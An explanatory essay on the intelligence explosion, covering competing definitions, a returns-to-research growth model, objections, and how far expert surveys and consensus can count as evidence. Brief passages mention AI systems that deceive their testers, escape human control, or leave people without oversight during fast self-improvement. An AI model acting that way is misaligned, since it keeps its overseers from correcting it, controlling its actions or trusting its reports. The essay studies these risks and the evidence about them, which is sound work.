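# Expert consensus on the intelligence explosion: what would count as agreement, and what surveys of researchers can show

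## The intelligence explosion and the separate claims it contains

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems so much that years of progress take months or less. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the mid-1960s, and for decades mainly philosophers and a few computer scientists discussed it. It has since become a practical question because the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI now use their own systems to build the next ones, and they publish figures on how much of the work those systems do.

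People on both sides of the debate cite expert opinion. That opinion supports their case only if the experts meant the same thing by "intelligence explosion", and they often don't. Someone who claims that most researchers believe in an intelligence explosion (or that most don't) may be talking about a mechanism, a growth rate, a date or a catastrophe.

### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argues that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

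Everything in Good's argument before the conclusion is close to true by definition, but the conclusion isn't. As the Oxford researcher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good tacitly assumes that the process repeats: the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. But a process can repeat forever and still produce only a limited total gain. Suppose the first machine beats its predecessor by 10 points on some ability scale, the next machine adds 5 points, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. To conclude that there would be an explosion, Good needs a further premise about how large each improvement is compared with the last.

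It also needs a premise about time. Each time round the loop, someone or something has to design, train and test the new system. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He shows that if it stays fixed, capabilities cannot grow towards infinity at a finite date, however large the improvements become. They could still grow extremely fast.

### The feedback loop in current accounts

Good started from a machine already far more intelligent than any person. Recent accounts start from AI systems that do part of an AI researcher's job. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by academics and company researchers, describes a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research and development (R&D), they enlarge the effective research workforce. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which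 enlarge it again.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the short chunks of text that language models read and write) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's, so it is better evidence that the number would be large than for any particular number.

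Most of the current debate concerns software. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves AI software from loops in which it improves chip technology and chip production. The software loop could run much faster, because a company can use an improved system almost immediately, while new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

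Observers disagree about whether the loop has already started. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some see AI-assisted research as the early stages of what Good described, while others find it about as mundane as the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

### Four definitions

Two studies of expert opinion describe the idea to their respondents. One is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts sends to researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The other is a set of interviews with researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Their wordings appear here alongside Good's and the joint paper's.

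| Source | What counts as an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| Good | Machines that far surpass any person design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind |
| AI Impacts survey | Technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years |
| Field and colleagues | AI develops better AI, faster each time, with exponential growth in capabilities; past some point the process sustains itself without human intervention |
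| Chan and colleagues | AI drives an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less |

If AI systems did nearly all of a company's coding and experiments, a few hundred people still chose the directions, and five years of AI progress arrived in six months, that would be an intelligence explosion by the joint paper's definition. It wouldn't yet be one by the definition Field and colleagues gave their interviewees, because people would still be steering. If instead the people left and capabilities kept doubling every two years, growth would be exponential with no human intervention, as Field and colleagues' definition requires. But a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, which seems too slow for the joint paper's requirement of years of progress in months, though Good's definition gave no rate.

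The survey's definition also concerns technology in general, while the joint paper's concerns AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how AI systems might improve rapidly at the narrow skill of making AI algorithms more efficient without improving at the broader skills that matter to the rest of the economy. A researcher who expected this would, without contradiction, predict an intelligence explosion under one definition but not the other.

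Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for an even stricter case, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally; the infinity marks the point where the mathematical model stops describing reality. Cunningham and colleagues call the weaker case "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet defined "intelligence explosion" precisely enough to measure it.

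### Five claims in one phrase

Even with a fixed definition, a person who says "there will be an intelligence explosion" is usually asserting several things together:

1. AI systems can improve AI systems, in a loop.
2. AI systems will come to do most or all of the work of AI researchers.
3. Each gain will more than make up for the growing difficulty of the next, so that progress accelerates.
4. This will happen by a given date.
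5. The result will be dangerous.

Good's own record shows that the claims on this list can be right or wrong separately. He forecast that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. He was wrong about the date, but that is little evidence about whether the loop would accelerate once it started. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Chan and colleagues also expect large benefits, but they see three dangers in the speed itself: society has less time to adapt, people lose oversight of the systems, and a modest lead in AI becomes power that no other institution can check. They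 add that AI might also speed up safety research.

Someone can think each claim is likely and still think it unlikely that all five are true. If they give the first claim an 80% chance, and each later claim an 80% chance assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

The step from a loop to an accelerating loop causes the most confusion, and it is easiest to see with numbers. Write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

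dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, labour grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of quality then comes sooner than the one before if λ is larger than β, and later if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called "returns to research effort", or r, so the dividing line is r = 1.

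Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both believe that AI will do all AI research and build better AI. Both expect the first doubling to take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of AI training. Ana accepts the values that Chan and colleagues take from a study by Ho and Whitfill, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. Ben thinks ideas get harder to find more quickly, so he raises β to 1.79. The same formula then makes each doubling take 31% longer than the last. His nine doublings take twelve and a half years, and progress slows to less than a tenth of its initial speed.

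Ben agrees that the loop exists but thinks it fizzles out. His view isn't eccentric, since his value of r, 0.78, lies inside the 90% credible interval for two of the three subfields of AI that Ho and Whitfill examined. A survey that asked Ana and Ben only whether AI can improve itself would record them as agreeing.

### Objections and replies

The best-developed objection is Ben's. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human general intelligence, but disputes the growth assumptions. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. The number of approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the United States fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between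 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because the industry added people and money. Thorstad argues that growth claims this strong need correspondingly strong evidence. Computing power is a separate concern, because researchers have to run experiments to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025) analysed limited data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and found that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Tasks that resist automation also limit the speedup. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at the old pace, research would go only ten times faster. Training runs that last three months or longer also limit how short each round can be. Some gains have low ceilings too, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, since code that already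 runs at 50% efficiency can only improve by a factor of two.

Defenders of the idea accept that returns diminish. They reply that chip makers had to bring in extra researchers from outside, whereas here the research produces research labour, so acceleration depends on whether the labour grows faster than the difficulty. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, suggest that it does, and if they are correct, Ana is right. But the estimates are open to doubt. They come from years in which computing power was also growing fast, so they may count gains that hardware made possible as software gains, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, since it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, while the standard model, as Ord presents it, caps λ at 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. On computing power, defenders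 reply that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and might get better at it. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. On tasks that resist automation, Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Davidson and others that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive growth despite bottlenecks, though nobody has good data on which tasks those will be. Developers can also partly avoid long training runs by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training. These replies show that the objections aren't decisive, but not that the loop will accelerate.

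### The evidence in late 2026

The companies' figures show automation rising quickly. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and the share of R&D work its systems complete with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. GovAI's summary of the joint paper adds that OpenAI reports systems routinely completing research tasks that would take its staff days. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, according to the system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of AI that designs its own successor unaided, "We are not there yet." Rapid automation without a doubled pace is possible if the work people still do is what limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues offer the most direct estimate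 of the loop's strength, which is how much AI research productivity rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a rise of at least 15%, and their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9%, or 60% of that threshold. The estimate relies on reported gains among engineers, and it has been going up. A loop below the threshold can also speed up progress for as long as companies keep adding chips and staff. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of these researchers wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". This uncertainty is partly due to missing data, since Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much of their research budgets the companies spend on running AI systems to do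 research.

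## When agreement among scientists is evidence that a claim is true

Few people can check the published estimates of returns to research effort themselves, so most have to rely on what experts think. How much they learn from expert agreement depends on whether the experts would have agreed even if the claim were false.

### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the amount by which the evidence should move someone who already has an opinion. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 25% becomes 1 to 3:

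odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 25% chance of being true, then hears that a panel of specialists has endorsed it. If such panels endorse 90% of true claims and 15% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 6. The reader's odds should rise from 1:3 to 6:3, or a probability of 67%. But if the organizers picked people who already believed the claim, so that the panel would have endorsed 90% of false claims too, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 25%. The result also depends on the starting probability, so a reader who began at 1% should rise to only about 6% after hearing from the first panel.

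The philosopher Alvin Goldman applied this test to experts, as Boaz Miller explains in *When is consensus knowledge based?* One expert's agreement with another is further evidence for a claim only to the extent that the agreement was more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A thousand disciples who repeat whatever their guru says therefore add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

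Experts can also agree in public for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. Miller's example is a 1956 report on atomic radiation by leading geneticists for the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists disagreed widely about safe doses, but they hid this because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. They had those motives whatever the safe dose was, so the likelihood ratio of their public agreement was close to 1.

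### Many judges and shared mistakes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that the majority of a group can be right much more often than its individual members. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. It is wrong only if at least 51 people err, and on average about 40 do. With 11 people, the majority is right about 75% of the time.

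Each vote has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and opposing votes cancel. A split of 61 to 40 leaves 21 votes uncancelled, so the combined ratio is 1.5^21, or about 5,000.

If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the same arithmetic makes the majority right about 2% of the time. Experts could be in this position if their training taught them a mistaken theory or their field's history set a misleading precedent. Condorcet's theorem can't be used to find out whether judges are more likely to be right than wrong. Someone has to check their answers to similar questions.

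The theorem also assumes that people err independently, which is not true of any real profession. Suppose 1,000 judges, each right 60% of the time, split 511 to 489. Under the theorem's assumptions, the 22-vote margin gives a likelihood ratio of more than 7,000 in favour of the majority. That ratio is not credible, because 1,000 independent judges of this quality would almost never split so evenly, and the split is therefore better evidence that the assumptions are false than that the majority is right.

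A formula from statistics gives the cost of shared mistakes. Suppose n people estimate some quantity, with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. (This r has nothing to do with the returns to research effort, which economists also call r.) Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand experts carry the weight of about 10 independent ones. Recruiting more of the same kind is nearly pointless, since the figure can never exceed 1/r, which is 10, however many join. Halving the correlation to 0.05 raises it to about 20. The formula is about averages, but votes behave in much the same way. On a standard model of correlated votes, 1,000 judges who are each right 60% of the time and whose errors correlate at 0.1 produce a correct majority about three times in four, when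 independent judges would practically always do so.

A correlation of 0.1 doesn't seem high for AI researchers, many of whom read the same papers, extrapolate the same charts and work for the same few companies.

Experts can still work together. Miller argues against Goldman that large groups can divide up the work, and that discussion catches errors people working alone would miss. Problems arise when people share a mistake that nobody has checked. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that experts should weigh the evidence for themselves instead of relying on other people's word. If an expert simply goes along with colleagues, their agreement adds no evidence that the claim is true.

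### What else could explain the agreement?

Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, treats a consensus as an event that needs an explanation. Experts might agree because they share knowledge, but they might also agree because somebody threatened them or because they share an interest or a prejudice. Agreement is a good but fallible sign of knowledge when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Tucker argues that shared knowledge becomes a stronger explanation relative to its rivals if the group is large, uncoerced, and "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that its members have no other trait in common that could explain their agreement.

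*How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (Godfrey, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Tucker argues that agreement is evidence when it is uncoerced and comes from a large, varied group. Soviet biologists' agreement with Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation was no evidence for it, because those who rejected it risked the Gulag. The people who accept evolution include the secular and the religious, of many faiths, while creationists are nearly all biblical fundamentalists, and almost all of those are American Protestants. Hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions are usually enough, but four scientists who agree may be a professor, her assistant, her former student and a colleague who needs her vote for tenure. When only a handful of people are competent to judge, Tucker thinks they may well know the answer, but outsiders can't infer it from their agreement and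 have to follow their reasoning.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon objects that even a mixed group can agree by accident, when different biases happen to lead its members to the same view. Miller thinks this happened with stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists blamed excess acid and dismissed the rival theory that bacteria were responsible. An eminent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies stood to lose from a one-time cure because they sold antacids that patients took continuously. In 1984 Barry Marshall resorted to infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

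Tucker replies that such coincidences are rare because the probabilities multiply, but how rare they are depends on the strength of the biases. Suppose three camps each have a different bias, and each bias gives its camp a 50% chance of accepting a certain false claim. All three then accept it only 12.5% of the time. If true claims win agreement 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 6.4. If each camp's chance of accepting the false claim is instead 90%, all three accept it 73% of the time and the ratio falls to 1.1. Miller argues that biases this strong are fairly common, and that experts who do know the truth may fail to agree because of rivalry or misunderstanding, which lowers the ratio further.

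He also rejects Tucker's insistence on complete agreement. If 100 people each have a 95% chance of believing something, the chance that all of them do is below 1%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. A little dissent can even strengthen the evidence, because it suggests that people who disagree are free to say so.

Solomon counts a consensus as justified only when one theory has all the empirical success. *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, a reply to her book, objects that arguably no theory has ever met this standard, not even plate tectonics, her model case.

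### Miller's and Vickers' tests

Miller concludes that Tucker wants a mixed group mainly because mixed groups tend to use different kinds of evidence. He therefore recommends asking about the evidence directly, and proposes three conditions that a consensus can meet to varying degrees.

Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim only if they share standards, so that they are all agreeing to the same thing. At a UN population conference in Cairo in 1994, delegations endorsed a document that let each country interpret terms such as "women's empowerment" in its own way, so their agreement could not have been based on shared knowledge. The experts needn't agree about everything. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, but they all use the same equations, so their consensus covers whatever follows from those equations.

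The scientists who agree must also have varied lines of evidence that seem to support the same conclusion, and they must not have ignored or suppressed contrary evidence. Miller says "seem" because there is no neutral method for weighing, say, animal studies against studies of patients.

Finally, the experts must be socially diverse. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by several kinds of study with no obvious flaw in common. It then turns out that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the funding now explains the agreement better than the truth of the claim does.

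In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) offers outsiders a way to judge a scientific claim without assessing the evidence themselves. He argues that a claim will last as long as science does if the scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. Requiring 100% would be unworkable because a few people give absurd answers to any survey. He says that no claim meeting this test has ever been overturned. He doesn't trust majorities in general, and in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* he includes many scientists' fierce opposition to continental drift among the views since overturned. *Trusting Expert Consensus*, a forum post that reviews examples from a variety of fields, treats dissent below 5% as negligible and gives much less weight to bare majorities.

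Vickers' historical record is weaker than it sounds, because nobody polled most of these communities at the time. We can only reconstruct whether the acid theory of ulcers ever had 95% support among relevant scientists, and anyone doing so today knows that the theory failed. Still, the test is very demanding, and Vickers observes that claims pass it only when a huge mass of direct evidence supports them. Polling living scientists is also difficult. The online magazine Coda Story reports that Vickers' trial survey got a high response but nearly worthless data, because an open-ended question led the scientists to debate whether grass really has a colour.

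### What the climate studies counted

Human-caused climate change is the usual example of a consensus that passes such tests. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes analysed the abstracts of 928 journal articles from 1993 to 2003 that a database listed under "global climate change". Three-quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that people are changing the climate, and none disagreed. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

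John Cook and colleagues ran a larger count in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013). Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011, classifying 32.6% as endorsing human-caused warming, 0.7% as rejecting it, 0.3% as uncertain and 66.4% as taking no position. The famous 97% figure is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position. Cook's team also asked scientists to rate their own papers. About 1,200 replied, and 97% of the papers they rated as taking a position endorsed human causation.

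Critics mainly dispute what counts as an endorsement. Most of the endorsing abstracts did so implicitly, for example by proposing ways to cut emissions, which assumes that emissions cause warming. Only about 65 stated that people cause more than half of the warming, and about ten put the share lower. *Climate Consensus and "Misinformation"*, by David Legates and colleagues, accepted just 41 of the 65 and so put the consensus at 0.3% of all abstracts. That figure can't be right as a measure of opinion, because it counts every paper that is silent on the question as a failure to agree. Astronomers don't state in each abstract that the Earth goes round the Sun, though they agree that it does. But Legates and colleagues are correct that "people contribute to warming" and "people cause most of it" are different claims, and Cook's headline figure combines them.

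The economist Richard Tol, who accepts that people are warming the climate, criticised the raters because they came from a website devoted to rebutting climate scepticism and because pairs of them initially disagreed on a third of the abstracts. Authors' ratings of their own papers address much of this criticism, though only about 14% of those Cook's team contacted took part.

The papers rely on several kinds of evidence. If they all used one dataset, even a perfect count would be weak evidence. Physicists showed in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Chemists can identify carbon from fossil fuels in the air by its isotopes. Satellites and balloons have found that the upper atmosphere is cooling while the surface warms, which is what we would expect if greenhouse gases, rather than a brighter Sun, were causing the warming. The scientists work in countries with opposed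 interests, including oil exporters. They could all be wrong only if many unrelated errors had led to the same conclusion, which is why the likelihood ratio is so high.

Climate scientists agreed on how carbon dioxide warms the planet without agreeing on how much. Between 1979 and 2013, the standard estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide hardly changed from a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

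### Which parts of the intelligence explosion could pass

Scientists can agree about future events. Astronomers, for example, agree to within seconds on when the Moon will cover the Sun over Luxor on 2 August 2027. Scientists can also agree that a process occurs before anyone has observed it directly. Geologists had accepted by about 1970 that continents move, but instruments first measured the movement in the 1980s. Historians never observe the events they study, yet Tucker (2004) argues in *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge* that their agreement can indicate knowledge. Each of these fields has either a well-tested theory or several independent kinds of evidence left by what it studies. The table applies the conditions to the five claims that people usually make together when they predict an intelligence explosion.

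| Claim | Shared standards | Varied evidence | Large and diverse group of judges | 95% agreement before the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems can improve AI systems, in a loop | Yes, for measured gains on stated tasks | Yes: company records, outside tests, published methods | Yes | Possible soon |
| AI will do most or all AI research | Only with an agreed list of tasks | Partly | Limited, since companies hold the best data | Possible for "most", but perhaps only shortly before |
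| Gains will outpace the growing difficulty | Yes: returns above or below 1 | A few indirect methods | Small, but includes economists | Possible for present returns, doubtful for later ones |
| It will happen by a given date | Yes | No tested theory of timing | Yes | No |
| The result will be dangerous | No, until someone names the danger | For some dangers | Needs fields outside AI | Only for particular dangers |

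Like the claim that carbon dioxide traps heat, a version of the claim that AI can improve AI can be tested now by anyone with the right equipment, and people with no stake in the AI companies can repeat the tests. But the version that nearly everyone could accept is also the weakest, since even Ben, who expects the loop of AI improving AI to die out, accepts it.

Evidence that AI is taking over researchers' work will build up as it happens, since outsiders could in principle watch AI's share of the tasks rise from half to four-fifths to nearly all. But the people with the best view are a few hundred or a few thousand employees of competing companies, many of whom own shares and have signed confidentiality agreements. These pressures are milder than the coercion under Lysenko, but they are another possible explanation for agreement among the employees. Suppose that 80% of them would announce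 that automation is nearly complete if it were, and 60% would do so if it weren't. An announcement from any one of them would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. An admission that progress had stalled would be stronger evidence, because it would go against the speaker's interest. It is also impossible to confirm that AI can do all of the tasks until it has mastered the last few.

Experts have an unusually clear standard for acceleration, which is whether returns to research effort exceed 1. Economists and AI researchers can estimate these returns from the history of algorithms, from experiments with more or less computing power, and from the productivity of staff who use AI. If these methods converged on a figure well above 1, the agreement would be strong evidence, but only about research in which people and AI systems work together at current levels of ability. Nobody can measure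 in advance whether returns would stay above 1 after several more doublings. Climate scientists were in a similar position when they agreed on the mechanism of warming for decades without narrowing the range for its strength.

Predicted dates are the claims about an intelligence explosion least suited to being established by expert consensus. Astronomers can forecast an eclipse because they have a theory that has predicted thousands of them, but no theory has predicted the timing of even one intelligence explosion. Most people who forecast one give probabilities, which 95% of a profession wouldn't call established facts. Experts could all say "50% by 2035" and turn out to be well calibrated, which would be useful, but they would be agreeing on how uncertain to be about the date.

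The word "dangerous" is vague, like the terms in the Cairo document. One person may use it to mean that AI systems escape human control and another to mean that a single company gains too much power, yet both can sign the same statement. Researchers could reach a real consensus on narrower claims, such as that systems with certain training deceive their testers under certain conditions, because different laboratories can repeat the experiment. Whether society could adapt in time depends on institutions, and AI researchers have no special expertise in those.

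Vickers has a good reason for telling people to count scientists instead of reading the evidence. In mature science there is so much evidence that, as *Second level evidence for future proof science* summarises his view, no single scientist could master all of it. But the direct evidence on the acceleration claim consists of a small number of papers, and the number of specialists is closer to Tucker's handful than to his dispersed hundreds. An outsider who wants to know whether the loop would accelerate will learn more from how the specialists reached their estimates than from how many of them agree.

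### Is the dispute about technology or about history?

All this assumes that evidence about AI could bring experts to agree, which Fisher and Severini (2025) doubt in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that disagreement about whether AI will transform society is mostly disagreement about the history of technology and how to project it forward. In their account, three questions divide the "transformationalists", who expect a transformation, from the "skeptics": whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what period anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate. They hold that the answers are "not liable to scientific proof".

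Fisher and Severini's best example is the long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil holds that each technology follows an S-curve, with fast growth and then a plateau, but that successive technologies add up to endless exponential growth. Modis thinks the total will flatten too. They can't be disagreeing much about the facts, since Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's book. The data didn't settle the argument because something on a standard S-curve is still growing at 99% of the pure exponential rate when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, so early observations fit both men's curves. Each has to rely on a general view of how technologies develop, which can mislead. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption that levelled off at about 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini put current use in the United States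 at around 92%.

By the time a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, its proportional growth rate has fallen to half that of the exponential curve it first resembled. Evidence can't settle early on whether growth will level off, but the question can be tested against data later.

Fisher and Severini's own treatment of innovation points the same way. They compare the growth of bottlenecks with the growth of innovations. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates, and if innovations grow faster, the result is a singularity. This is a close relative of the question whether returns to research effort are above 1, and they bring data to it. They cite a finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and they regard it as a problem for the transformationalists. If data can be a problem for an answer, then the question is at least partly scientific.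 (The finding also does less damage than they suggest, since even Ana, who expects an explosion, accepts that ideas get harder to find.)

Their question about biology has little bearing on an intelligence explosion. The philosopher John Searle, whom they cite, is best known for imagining a system that gives perfect answers in Chinese without understanding the language. An AI system that designed better AI systems without understanding them would accelerate progress just as much as one that understood them.

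If Fisher and Severini were right that the dispute is mainly about how to read history, new AI systems would rarely change anyone's mind, because they don't change the history of coal, microchips and the internet. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. His temperament and the historical record hadn't changed, but he had seen what the latest models could do. Hinton is only one researcher, but Fisher and Severini themselves accept that many questions about whether current methods will keep scaling are highly technical.

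Fisher and Severini's argument is strongest for claims that go beyond the available measurements. Someone who believes that returns above 1 will persist through ten more doublings, or who names a date decades ahead, relies on a view about how long trends last. Fisher and Severini also suspect that some of the apparent agreement has a common source. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set aside Kurzweil's arguments and relied on expert surveys, but many of the experts surveyed may have absorbed Kurzweil's outlook. If so, their errors were correlated and the surveys counted one argument many times.

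Fisher and Severini want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate, and the correlation formula gives this proposal some support. Doubling a group of 1,000 AI researchers whose errors correlate at 0.1 is equivalent to adding less than a twentieth of one independent expert. Adding 50 historians and economists, whose errors correlate at 0.1 with each other but not with those of the AI researchers, is equivalent to adding about eight. This holds only if the newcomers judge the question about as accurately as the AI researchers do, which is more plausible when the question is how long technological trends last than when it is whether a training method will scale.

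## Whose opinion is counted

No field, including history, economics and AI research, trains people to judge every part of the claim that AI will soon speed up its own development. An engineer can tell whether a model writes good code without knowing how quickly research gets harder. Anyone who appeals to "the experts" has therefore chosen some experts over others, and that choice can determine the answer.

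### Five kinds of expert

Surveys most often go to people who publish at AI conferences. These researchers know how models are built and why promising methods fail. They number many thousands across many countries, so they come closer than any other candidate group to the large and varied community that Tucker and Vickers ask for. But writing a paper on AI doesn't make someone an expert on the automation of AI research. A person can publish on finding tumours in scans without having studied returns to research effort. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, only 10.3% of its 2023 respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs.

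Staff at the leading AI companies know what unreleased models can do, how much daily work those models take over and where projects get stuck. This advantage may grow. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models internal if they can speed up AI research, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. Company staff also have the most money at stake.

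Economists who study growth know how research effort has turned into progress in other industries and how one slow step can hold back a whole process, so they are well suited to judge whether gains will outpace the growing difficulty of the next gain. They are less qualified to say whether an AI system can replace a researcher, and their data come from a world in which people did the research, which is what AI would change. Long experience of steady growth in rich countries may make them too quick to dismiss anything faster, while the few who choose to write about explosive growth may be inclined to expect it.

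Professional forecasters have shown skill at making accurate predictions, which the other groups mostly haven't. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific numerical predictions and then measures their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Forecasters who expect to be scored have a reason to report honest probabilities, but that reason weakens when the outcome won't be known for decades. Forecasters also usually know less about AI than the people who build it.

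People who study AI risk for a living know the arguments best, including the objections. But people who find the idea of an intelligence explosion silly are unlikely to make a career of studying it, and donors who share that view are unlikely to fund the work. Most people in the field would probably take the idea seriously whether or not it were true, so their agreement is only weak evidence for it. Agreement among professional critics of AI hype is weak evidence too, because they would have something to lose by changing their minds. An outsider learns more from either group's arguments than from the number of people in it who agree.

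None of these groups is best placed to judge all five claims that people combine in "there will be an intelligence explosion". Forecasters' opinions, for example, deserve the most weight on dates, but company staff know far more about how much research AI already does. Reporting a single percentage of "experts" who agree hides these differences.

### Who pays the experts

Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports that in September 2026 several employees of AI companies warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Business Today, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all endorsed slower development, and many investors responded by selling shares. If the warnings were meant to advertise how powerful the companies' products are, as a cynic might suspect, they worked badly. Another possible motive is to influence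 regulation. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports some sceptics' argument that talk of doomsday could produce rules that favour large companies over small competitors.

A speaker's incentives help us judge sincerity. Anthropic looks more valuable when it reports that its systems do more research, so it has a reason to estimate high. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly. He had nothing obvious to gain by this, which is a good reason to believe he was sincere. But a sincere person can still be wrong about how fast research gets harder, and experience training models doesn't settle that question.

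People's opinions about AI also affect whether they stay at AI companies. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk, and that Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. A poll of current staff would include Nanda but miss Ladish and Coxon.

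Nanda and Ladish appear in a series of video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve present and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers admit that the twelve aren't representative. They approached people through their own contacts, people with something to say were most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. They had published only 12 of the 22 interviews they recorded. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. The series shows that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but it can't show what share of insiders are.

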